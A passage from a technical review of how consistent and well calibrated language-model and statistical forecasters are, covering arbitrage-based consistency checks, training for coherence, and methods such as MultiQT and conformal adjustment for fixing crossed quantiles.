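When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, the arbitrage profit of GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero, and rounding could explain most of the rest. They suggest that models may be capable of more coherent forecasts when induced to reason across events.

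This is weak evidence that the model's beliefs improved. A model that sees the full list needs only four probabilities that sum to one, and can add these to get the other ten. The sums come out right even if it gives every range 25%. Results for pairs of questions fit this explanation. Asking about an event and its complement together lowered the profit, but asking about two events without such a simple relation raised it. If a second question had led the model to reason more about the share, the second kind of pair should also have lowered the profit.

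Andrews and Sarkar report only the profit for joint questioning, not a Brier score, so it is unclear whether the four basic probabilities improved. They also tested joint questioning with only one model. The method is still good practice for anyone who needs several related probabilities, since a coherent set is easier to use.

Asking a model about each answer separately can reveal a likely error that asking about all the answers together would hide. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, propose ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer separately. The sum of these confidences, corrected for duplicate answers, was higher on average for questions that the model had answered wrongly.

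They used this total to correct the model's confidence. If $f(c)$ is the stated confidence in claim $c$, and $C$ is a set of claims of which only one can be true, the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{f(c)}{\max\{1,\ \sum_{c'\in C}f(c')\}}.$$

If a model gives 60% to each of two birth years, the correction lowers both to 50%, and if it gives 60% to each of six, the correction lowers them all to 17%. The full method averages the corrected confidence with the share of repeated samples in which the model gives the same answer. Compared with the best alternative, it reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 0.077 on one set of trivia questions and by 0.092 on a harder set. Part of that gain may come from the repeated samples. The correction also has an advantage over most coherence repairs because the direction of the error is known in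 advance. These models tend to be overconfident, and the formula can only lower their confidence.

### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

Forecasting questions about politics or technology rarely divide into neat ranges. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore took questions from prediction markets and news articles and used a language model to write related ones, such as a negation or a conjunction. The researchers asked each question separately and tested the answers against ten consistency rules. Their arbitrage measure is the profit a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker that uses a logarithmic score and takes the answers as its prices. A set of answers failed a check if this profit was at least 0.01, which corresponds to giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

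By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the market questions. It failed only 27% of the consequence checks, but that rule is easier to satisfy because it is an inequality.

The table shows how strongly each violation score correlated with the Brier score across forecasters, most of which were models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with different prompts. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

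| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P$ and "not $P$" sum to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If $P$ implies $Q$, $P$ is no likelier | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | $P$ plus $Q$ equals "$P$ or $Q$" plus "$P$ and $Q$" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "$P$ and $Q$" lies within the limits set by $P$ and $Q$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
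| Or | "$P$ or $Q$" lies within the limits set by $P$ and $Q$ | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "$P$ or $Q$" equals $P$ plus "$Q$ but not $P$" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | $P$ times "$Q$ given $P$" equals "$P$ and $Q$" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | $P$ equals its average over $Q$ and "not $Q$" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

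The conditional checks did best on both sets. Negation, the simplest check, had a positive correlation on one set and a negative one on the other, so it is a weak indicator of accuracy by itself. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability explains part of the pattern. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad academic exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not far below the arbitrage measure's 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure, based on how far the answers deviate from what random sampling would produce, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

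### From correlation to repair

Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate, but the dominance theorem for proper scoring rules can be used to estimate how much of the difference in accuracy incoherence causes directly. Projecting incoherent forecasts onto the coherent set lowers the total Brier penalty by at least the squared distance to that set, which is never less than the square of the arbitrage profit. For a profit of 0.1994, the reduction is at least 0.040 over 14 events, or 0.0028 per event. This is about 15% of the gap between the best and worst models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, so incoherence alone noticeably reduces accuracy in the worst case.

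For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain that projection can guarantee is negligible. If a forecast has that model's mean profit of 0.0021, some coherent forecast lies within 0.0021 of every stated probability, so the guaranteed gain is at most $0.0021^2\approx0.000004$ per event. Among models that are already fairly coherent, a link between coherence and accuracy must therefore come mainly from something else, such as general ability, which projection would not change.

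Paleka and colleagues tested ArbitrageForecaster, a method for making a model's forecasts more consistent. It takes a question, generates related ones, and asks the base model about each. It then finds the consistent probabilities that a bettor would trade towards and returns the new probability for the original question. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the base model and enforced rules for negation, paraphrase or expected evidence, in some runs applying the method to its own output up to four times. Violations of the enforced rules fell, most of all for negation. But the researchers saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the checks they had not enforced.

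This does not contradict the theorem, because its guarantee covers the answers to $P$ and "not $P$" together. Suppose the base model gives 50% to $P$ and 60% to "not $P$". The repair changes them to about 45% and 55%, which lowers the total Brier penalty by only 0.005, whether or not $P$ happens. But ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to $P$. The penalty on that answer rises from 0.25 to about 0.30 if $P$ happens and falls to about 0.20 if it does not.

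Forecasts adjusted to satisfy a consistency rule may still not satisfy it exactly. If a question gets 50%, its paraphrase 60% and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%, averaging each forecast with the next gives 55% and 65%, which still differ. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a forecaster could pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to every question.

### Which answer is wrong

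The correlations above compare different forecasters, but a repair changes the answers of one forecaster, so it matters more whether that forecaster's inconsistent answers are also its inaccurate ones. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested this by giving seven recent models problems that have exact answers.

In one kind of problem, the prompt describes a source's record of past reports, and the model has to judge a new claim by that source. In separate sessions, Potash asked for the probability of the claim, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful or careless. Suppose the model gives 70% to "careful", and gives the claim 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. Then its answer for the claim should be

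$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78.$$

If the model answers 70% when asked directly, that answer is inconsistent with its estimates for the parts of the question. Potash measured the gap in log-odds, which convert a probability $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gap here is 0.42.

The best models were close to coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, had the largest average gap, at 0.37. Longer reasoning didn't explain the difference, since the two most coherent models used far fewer reasoning tokens than most of the others.

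Potash also worded some questions three ways to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but after he removed the variation between wordings, 0.11 remained for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. (The 0.28 can exceed the average gap because large gaps count more in its calculation.) Averaging several wordings should therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

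Within every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap between the two answers was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the gap does not show which answer is more accurate. The table gives the average error, in log-odds, for cases where the gap exceeded 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had too few such cases to compare.

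| Model | Error of the direct answer | Error of the answer built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

Replacing the direct answer with the one built from parts would make every model look coherent on this test. In these cases, it would lower Gemini's average error by a quarter but raise Haiku's by more than half. A large gap between the two answers is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but repairing the forecast requires separate evidence about which of the model's answers are more reliable.

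### Training on outcomes

Training could in principle do more than correcting a model's answers afterwards, because it changes the model itself. The most direct approach is to reward accurate forecasts and check whether coherence also improves. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They then trained Qwen3-8B on these questions with reinforcement learning to produce OpenForecaster.

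For each question, the model gives one answer and a probability $q$ that it is right. The reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a true chance $r$ of being right, the expected reward is $2rq-q^2$, which is highest at $q=r$, where it equals $r^2$. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of at most 0.01, and a model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward of 1 for every right answer. This bonus does not depend on $q$, so the expected reward is still highest at $q=r$.

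Accuracy and calibration both improved. On new questions from May to August 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B. Its calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

The reward never compares two answers, so every change in coherence is a side effect. The table shows average arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks for questions that resolve by 2028.

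| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| Chained conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
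| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, but the detailed results support only 15%. On the second measure of consistency, the main text reports an improvement of 19%, while the detailed results show 4%.

Coherence on the conditional checks, which had tracked accuracy best across models, improved only slightly, and coherence on negation got much worse. So a model can become a better forecaster without becoming more coherent on every rule, and a correlation across models is a poor guide to how training will change a single model. The training questions may explain the result for negation. Nearly all of them asked for a short answer, most often a person's name or a place, and the model gave a probability only for its own best guess. Just 2,000 were yes-or-no questions, so the model had little practice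 at estimating both the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't.

### Training on arbitrage profit

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes also training models for coherence directly, using the arbitrage profit as a penalty. A computer generates events whose logical relations it knows, the model assigns them probabilities, and a linear program finds the largest profit a bettor could guarantee at those probabilities. Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing which events happened. Its gradient is also simple. If the bettor's best portfolio contains $b_i$ tickets on event $i$, raising that event's probability slightly lowers the profit by $b_i$ times the increase.

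In the earlier stock-return example, the probabilities of two narrow ranges added up to less than the probability of the wide range they make up. The penalty would push the narrow ranges' probabilities up and the wide range's down with equal force, regardless of which is wrong. Andrews ran no training experiments. He stresses that a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs, so the penalty has to be combined with other training signals.

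Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on simple facts, with a penalty for contradictions between a claim and its negation and between the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. Contradictions between claims and their negations almost disappeared, but two of the four runs collapsed. The model either gave 50% to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

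He then added a Brier penalty on claims known to be true or false and selected each run's best checkpoint on held-out data. The table gives averages over ten runs. The first three columns of numbers measure arbitrage profit. The penalty did not include transitivity ("A is older than B, B is older than C").

| Model | Negation | Two formats | Transitivity | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
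| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.0036 | 55.3% |
| Trained on facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 0.0200 | 83.2% |
| With both penalties | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 0.0015 | 84.8% |

Coherence improved greatly without a loss of accuracy. Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but slightly less coherent, which is further evidence that accuracy and coherence can change independently. Coherence also improved on transitivity, which the penalty did not cover, although the violations there were small to begin with. In the first experiment, the penalty had brought no clear improvement on conjunctions, which it also did not cover. Dragonevskiy reports accuracy on new facts but not calibration, so it is unclear whether the probabilities became more trustworthy.

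To find out which penalty produced the gains, he removed the arbitrage penalty and kept the Brier penalty. The violation for negation was then 0.118, so knowing the truth of some claims accounted for part of that gain. The profit between formats stayed at 0.137, no better than with facts alone, so that improvement required the arbitrage penalty.

He also compared training with repairing the untrained model's answers by projecting them onto the coherent set. The repair raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The Brier score can improve when accuracy falls. Suppose a true claim gets 60% in one wording and 20% in another. Averaging gives 40% for both, so neither answer is above 50% any more, but the total Brier penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.72.

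Results for larger models are less encouraging. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter version ended with near-chance accuracy on facts, though a few exploratory runs with different penalty weights avoided this. Before any training, this model had almost no measured incoherence within a single format, because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. On mountain heights and river lengths, where its knowledge was weak, the median profit from betting against its answers across claims, negations and paraphrases was above 0.42 (the maximum for a pair of bets is 0.5), so it often gave nearly opposite answers with near certainty.

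### Rewards for agreement

Pres and colleagues propose a broader version of the same idea. Their objective adds a term for consistency to ordinary training:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual training objective, $y_i$ is the model's answer to prompt $x_i$, and $\phi$ is higher when the answers are consistent with each other. Another language model can score $\phi$, so the method can be used for questions without exact logical relations. Pres and colleagues present no new experiment. They warn that a model might satisfy $\phi$ by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict, and that consistency may make it too rigid where context should matter. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study such flaws. Andrews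 mentions a similar proposal by Lee and colleagues (2025) to add consistency rewards to the training of forecasters.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a self-consistency loss on multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer the same question many times in one session, with its earlier answers visible. Its own random answers contain no new information about the question, so its probabilities should not change on average, which is called the martingale property. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilized.

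Their loss treats the model's later probabilities as fixed targets and trains its early ones to match them, without needing correct answers. They trained on questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and drift also fell on two other question sets. This shows that the improvement transfers to new questions, but they did not test whether it transfers to other relations, such as negations or conjunctions.

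The table compares an ordinary single question with repeated answering before and after training. In both repeated conditions, the prompt included five earlier answers from the model.

| Question set | Accuracy: ordinary / untrained / trained | Calibration error: ordinary / untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% / 61.2% / 62.2% | 0.246 / 0.128 / 0.157 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% / 80.7% / 80.5% | 0.125 / 0.126 / 0.085 |
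| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% / 78.0% / 77.0% | 0.107 / 0.197 / 0.067 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The trained model was better calibrated than the ordinary one on all three sets, but on TinyMMLU the prompt alone gave better calibration than the prompt plus training. The result also depends on the number of earlier answers in the prompt. With one earlier answer instead of five, the trained model's calibration error on AI2-ARC was 0.194, worse than with an ordinary question. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift makes a model more consistent with itself but does not guarantee good calibration. The loss does not measure whether the probabilities on which the model settles are right, so a model that settles on a wrong answer is trained to give that answer sooner.

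## How restoring order affects calibration

Sorting and isotonic projection never raise the total pinball loss of a quantile forecast, but they can make its coverage much worse. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its 40% and 60% quantiles are 0.4 and 0.6. On odd days, a model forecasts 0.8 at the 40% level and 0.2 at the 60% level. On even days, it forecasts 0 and 1. Over many days, the outcome falls below the two forecasts 40% and 60% of the time, so coverage is correct. Sorting changes these rates to 10% and 90%, and isotonic projection changes them to 25% and 75%.

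For this outcome, the chance of landing at or below a forecast equals the forecast. The outcome therefore falls at or below the 40% forecast on 80% of odd days and no even days, averaging 40%. It falls at or below the 60% forecast on 20% of odd days and all even days, averaging 60%. Both levels have perfect marginal calibration, even though the quantiles cross every other day.

The expected pinball loss of a forecast $q$ at level $\tau$ is $\tfrac12\tau(1-q)^2+\tfrac12(1-\tau)q^2$. The table gives the sum of the losses at the two levels, averaged over odd and even days.

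| Forecast | Odd days | Even days | Coverage at 40% level | Coverage at 60% level | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Sorted | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.34 |
| Projected | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.325 |
| True quantiles | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 40% | 60% | 0.24 |

The original forecast was calibrated only because its errors cancelled. At the 40% level, its coverage was 40 percentage points too high on odd days and 40 points too low on even days. Sorting makes the odd-day coverage 20 points too low and leaves the even-day coverage unchanged. This halves the size of the odd-day error, but average coverage is now 30 points too low because the errors no longer cancel.

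The original calibration was also less useful than it looks, because it did not give intervals the right coverage. The interval between the 40% and 60% quantiles should contain 20% of outcomes, but it contains 50%, because it contains every outcome on even days and, being reversed, none on odd days. Ding and colleagues note that calibrated quantiles give intervals with the right long-run coverage only if the quantiles are in order.

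### How far coverage can move

Sorting two crossed forecasts affects coverage only when the outcome lands between them. Before sorting, the lower-level forecast covers such an outcome and the higher-level one misses it, and sorting reverses this. If the outcome lands between crossed forecasts in a share $s$ of all cases, sorting lowers coverage at the lower level and raises it at the higher level, each by $s$. In the example, half of all days have a crossing, and on those days 60% of outcomes land between 0.2 and 0.8, so $s=0.3$.

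Projection replaces both forecasts with their average, which divides the same share of outcomes between the two levels. Outcomes between the smaller forecast and the average are added to coverage at the higher level, while those between the average and the larger forecast are removed from coverage at the lower level. Here, coverage changes by 15 points at each level.

With two levels, sorting can only lower coverage at the lower level and raise it at the higher one, if it changes coverage at all. This helps an overconfident model. If its 40% forecast covers 45% of outcomes, its 60% forecast covers 55%, and $s$ is 5%, sorting makes both exactly right. But if both levels are already calibrated on average, sorting makes both wrong whenever $s$ is above zero.

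With more levels, coverage at the middle ones can rise or fall. A repair changes only the forecasts that contain a crossing, so no level's coverage can change by more than the share of those forecasts. In the stock-price test described earlier, Chronos-2 had crossed quantiles on 0.04% of days, so sorting could have changed its coverage at any level by at most 0.04 percentage points. The conflict between order and calibration matters when crossings are common, as they often are after someone recalibrates each level separately.

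### Recalibrating one level at a time

A forecaster whose 90% quantiles keep turning out too low can raise them as the evidence comes in. The quantile tracker, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani introduced in 2023, does this with an offset $\theta_t$ that it adds to the model's forecast $b_t$. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the outcome is at or below $b_t+\theta_t$ and 0 otherwise. The next offset is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(c_t-\tau),$$

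where $\eta$ is the step size. At the 90% level with a step size of 10 beds, the tracker raises the forecast by 9 beds after a miss and lowers it by 1 bed after a success. These moves balance when the forecast covers nine outcomes for every one it misses.

Adding up $T$ updates gives the coverage error exactly:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t-\tau=\frac{\theta_1-\theta_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

Long-run coverage is therefore correct as long as the offset stays bounded, which it does if the original forecasts are never wrong by more than some amount $R$. An offset above $R$ makes the forecast cover any outcome, so the tracker lowers it. An offset below $-R$ makes the forecast miss, so the tracker raises it. This holds however the outcomes arise, even if an opponent chooses them after seeing the forecasts.

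Running a separate tracker for each level often makes the forecasts cross. When the outcome lands between two forecasts, the lower one moves up and the higher one moves down, closing the gap by $\eta(1-(\tau'-\tau))$ in total. For levels 5 percentage points apart, this is 95% of a full step $\eta$, so forecasts closer together than that will cross.

The 87% crossing rate mentioned earlier comes from a test of this kind. Ding and colleagues ran separate trackers on 15 teams' one-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in each of the 50 US states, taken from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

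### Why ordering the results is not enough

Ding and colleagues prove that neither sorting nor isotonic projection preserves calibration in general if the trackers run separately and their forecasts are ordered just before publication. Their proof uses a repeating eight-step sequence at the 50% and 75% levels, in which sorting changes the coverages to 37.5% and 87.5%.

A four-day cycle shows the problem at the 25% and 75% levels. Suppose demand is 103 beds every day, the step size is 16 beds, and the adjusted forecasts start at 100 and 106. The 25% forecast rises by 4 beds after a miss and falls by 12 after a success, while the 75% forecast rises by 12 after a miss and falls by 4 after a success. Each cell gives the 25% forecast and then the 75% forecast.

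| Day | Separate trackers | Sorted afterwards | Projected afterwards | MultiQT, hidden | MultiQT, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 106 | 100, 106 | 100, 106 | 100, 106 | 100, 106 |
| 2 | 104, 102 | 102, 104 | 103, 103 | 104, 102 | 103, 103 |
| 3 | 92, 114 | 92, 114 | 92, 114 | 92, 98 | 92, 98 |
| 4 | 96, 110 | 96, 110 | 96, 110 | 96, 110 | 96, 110 |
| Coverage | 25%, 75% | 0%, 100% | 25%, 100% | | 25%, 75% |

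On day 5, every column returns to its first-row value. The separate trackers have exactly the right coverage, but their forecasts cross on day 2. Sorting that day's forecasts makes the 25% forecast miss and the 75% forecast cover. Nobody sees the unsorted forecasts, but the trackers continue to update on their coverage.

Projected gradient descent, a standard way of optimising under constraints, does use the published forecast. It replaces the trackers' adjusted values with the ordered ones and starts the next update from there. Ding and colleagues show that this can fail too. For example, suppose the 20% and 30% forecasts both start at 100, with a step size of 10 beds. If demand is 110, the forecasts rise to 102 and 103. If demand is then 103, the first rises to 104 and the second falls to 96, and projection puts both back at 100. This undoes the rise in the 20% forecast from its two misses,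 so when the sequence repeats, that forecast never covers the outcome, while the 30% forecast covers it half the time. (Ding and colleagues give these coverages as 50% and 100%, which does not match their sequence.)

### The multi-level quantile tracker

The method that Ding and colleagues propose, the multi-level quantile tracker or MultiQT, keeps that record. It stores a hidden offset for each level and repeats three steps:

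1. Add the hidden offsets to the model's forecasts, and use isotonic projection to put the results in order.
2. Publish the ordered forecasts.
3. When the outcome is known, update each hidden offset according to whether the published forecast at that level covered it.

In the table, the hidden forecasts cross on day 2, so MultiQT publishes 103 at both levels. Both published forecasts cover the outcome, so the hidden ones move down, by 12 and 4 beds. The hidden forecasts are back in order the next day, and coverage over the four days is exactly 25% and 75%.

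The equation for the coverage error explains why this works. In MultiQT, $c_t$ is the coverage of the published forecast and $\theta_t$ is the hidden offset. The equation still holds because projection never changes the hidden offsets. If the forecasts are tracked separately and then put in order, the equation describes the unpublished forecasts instead. With projected gradient descent, the equation no longer holds because projection changes the offsets between updates.

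The last step is to show that the hidden offsets stay bounded. When the published forecasts for two levels lie on the same side of the outcome, both levels move in the same direction, and the higher one gains $\eta(\tau'-\tau)$ on the lower. If the forecasts lie on opposite sides, there is a gap between them, so a small enough step would not make them cross. An update from an ordered forecast therefore points towards other ordered forecasts, a condition that Ding and colleagues call inward flow. They prove that under this condition, projection does not weaken the correction that keeps a single tracker's offset bounded.

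This argument depends on ties, even though tied quantiles make projection awkward for density calculations. When two hidden forecasts cross, projection gives both the same published value, so both cover the outcome or both miss it, and the hidden crossing shrinks. If MultiQT sorted instead, it would publish 102 and 104 on day 2, the outcome would land between them, and the hidden forecasts would move further apart in the wrong order. The published interval would keep widening by 8 beds a day indefinitely, although demand never changes. Requiring a minimum gap between the published quantiles can cause the same failure.

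### What the guarantee requires

MultiQT assumes that the original forecasts are in order at every step and that their errors never exceed $R$. Outcomes can arrive late, as they do for four-week-ahead forecasts, if the delay is constant, though a longer delay weakens the guarantee. With $m$ levels, immediate feedback and hidden offsets that start at zero, the coverage errors satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_{t,k}-\tau_k\Big)^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac mT+\frac{2Rm^2}{\eta\,d\,T}},$$

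where $d$ is the distance from the most extreme level to 0 or 1.

This bound goes to zero, but far too slowly to be useful in an epidemic. The Forecast Hub's 23 levels start at 1%, so $d=0.01$. If the largest error is ten times the step size, the bound stays above 1 for more than a million weeks, and coverage error can never exceed 1. For a single tracker with the same step size, the corresponding bound is about 7 percentage points after 152 weeks. Ding and colleagues prove a faster rate when all levels start from the same point forecast, but with these numbers that bound would still be uninformative for more than 100,000 weeks. The case for using MultiQT on real forecasts therefore depends on the experiments.

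MultiQT also guarantees that, in the long run and with immediate feedback, its average pinball loss per level exceeds that of the original forecasts by at most half the step size. Smaller steps therefore tighten this bound but correct coverage more slowly. Ding and colleagues leave open whether every method must make this trade-off.

### COVID-19 deaths and renewable energy

In their experiments, Ding and colleagues chose the step size to favour calibration. They set it to a tenth of the 90% quantile of the absolute errors over the previous 50 time steps, with a minimum of 0.1, but the theorems assume a fixed step size.

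MultiQT was applied to each team's COVID-19 forecasts for each state at horizons of one to four weeks, in series lasting 68 to 152 weeks. Averaged over the states, calibration error fell for all 15 teams at all four horizons, and for most teams it ended close to zero. Pinball loss changed little and often improved slightly. One team's forecasts for California had been too low and too narrow from July 2020 to October 2022, and MultiQT brought their coverage close to the stated levels.

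The energy test used day-ahead forecasts for 264 wind sites and 226 proposed solar sites in Texas throughout 2018, with 99 quantile levels at six hours of the day. The original wind forecasts were generally too high and the solar forecasts too narrow. MultiQT made coverage nearly perfect and never raised loss substantially. It often lowered loss considerably for solar power, because the original solar forecasts were so badly calibrated.

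These are strong results for marginal calibration, since the data were real and the teams' forecasts had different faults. But the comparison is only with the unadjusted forecasts, so it does not measure how much coverage a forecaster would lose with the simpler alternative of running separate trackers and sorting their output.

The solar data also show that marginal calibration can be a poor guide to forecast quality. Solar output is always zero at 2 a.m., and the original forecasts were zero at every level. These forecasts were perfect, but each one covers the outcome 100% of the time, so by the usual measure the 10% forecast is 90 points off. MultiQT can correct this only by publishing a 10% forecast below zero on about nine nights out of ten. The minimum step of 0.1 megawatts keeps the resulting errors small, and Ding and colleagues note that nobody needs solar forecasts at that hour.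 The same problem arose in the ward example, where a forecast of 103 beds at both levels would have been perfect every day.

MultiQT also does not ensure that coverage is right for a particular kind of week, such as one in which deaths are rising. Ding and colleagues list stronger, conditional forms of calibration as future work.

### Conformal adjustment

A modeller can use conformal prediction to correct coverage in a single step if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Fakoor and colleagues describe a version of conformalized quantile regression that adjusts each quantile separately. To adjust the 90% quantile with 99 held-out cases, the modeller subtracts the forecast from the outcome in each case, takes the 90th smallest difference, and adds it to every future forecast. Under the same-distribution assumption, a new case's difference is equally likely to take any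 of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% probability of being at or below the 90th smallest held-out difference, however bad the model is.

The guarantee is again marginal. Unlike the quantile tracker, this method also depends on the future resembling the held-out data.

Each level gets its own correction, so the quantiles can cross again, as with any level-by-level recalibration. They cannot cross if every level starts from the same point forecast, because the corrections are then all quantiles of one list of differences. If the model's intervals vary in width, crossing is most likely at the inputs where they are narrowest, which is where the model is most confident.

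Tang and colleagues correct both ends of an interval by the same amount. For each held-out case, they measure how far the outcome lies outside the interval, counting the distance as negative if the outcome is inside. For an 80% interval and 99 held-out cases, the correction is the 80th smallest of these scores, which they subtract from the bottom of the interval and add to the top. Only a negative correction can make the ends cross, because it moves them together. A correction of −4 beds, for example, reverses any interval narrower than 8 beds. The penalty they use in training to keep the quantiles in order does not prevent this.

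A shared correction also guarantees less than a separate correction for each end of the interval. The interval still contains at least 80% of outcomes, but 18% could fall above it and only 2% below. A hospital manager who plans with the upper end therefore needs the separate correction.

### Whether to order before or after

Sorting the model's quantiles before the conformal adjustment preserves the conformal guarantee at every level, because the adjustment is the last step, but the adjusted quantiles may still cross. Sorting after the adjustment removes the crossings but can change coverage, for the same reason as in the first example.

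Sorting cannot reduce the coverage of the outermost interval. It gives the lowest level the smallest value and the highest level the largest, so this interval can widen but not narrow, and it still contains at least the target share of outcomes. The inner intervals can narrow and lose coverage. For example, if the adjusted 10% and 25% quantiles are 105 and 100 beds, sorting raises the 25% quantile to 105 and narrows the 50% interval from below.

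Fakoor and colleagues sorted first and adjusted afterwards. They tested 80% intervals from their ensemble on the same 34 datasets as before. Without the adjustment, coverage was close to 80% on average but too low on some datasets. With it, coverage reached at least 80% on every dataset. The intervals typically grew by up to 30% and never by more than 75%.

Coverage was higher than the theory guarantees. Fakoor and colleagues used a cross-validated form of the method, which makes fuller use of the data but has a guaranteed coverage slightly below 60% for an 80% interval. The test covers one interval at a time, so it doesn't show whether the adjusted quantiles at different levels stayed in order.

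A modeller who needs quantiles that are both ordered and calibrated can adjust their levels instead of their values. Suppose the model predicts a full distribution, so its quantiles are already in order. For each of 99 held-out cases, the modeller finds the predicted level at which the outcome fell. If the 90th smallest of these levels is 0.93, the model's 93% quantile becomes the new 90% forecast. The corrected levels come from one sorted list, so a higher stated level never gets a lower corrected one, and the forecasts stay in order at every input. The rank argument gives the same marginal guarantee as before. If the model predicts only a few quantiles, the modeller has to interpolate between them first, which makes the method less reliable in the tails.

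### Calibration of pretrained forecasters

The calibration of pretrained forecasters roughly indicates how much order contributes in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five of them on data that most had not seen in training, along with N-BEATS, an older neural network, and ARIMA, a classical statistical method. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between stated and observed coverage at nine levels from 10% to 90%.

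| Dataset | Chronos-Bolt | Moirai 2.0 | TimesFM 2.0 | TiRex | YingLong | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.6 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
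| Reported crimes, daily | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patents, monthly | 17.6 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

ARIMA's quantiles cannot cross because they come from a bell curve, yet they have the largest calibration errors on five of the six datasets. On the reviews, its intervals contained 35 percentage points more outcomes than they should have. But these results are a poor test of ARIMA itself, because something in the set-up probably inflated its uncertainty. Even on simulated bell-curve noise, which ARIMA can describe perfectly, its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. That extra width alone would produce a calibration error of about 11 points, close to the measured 12.

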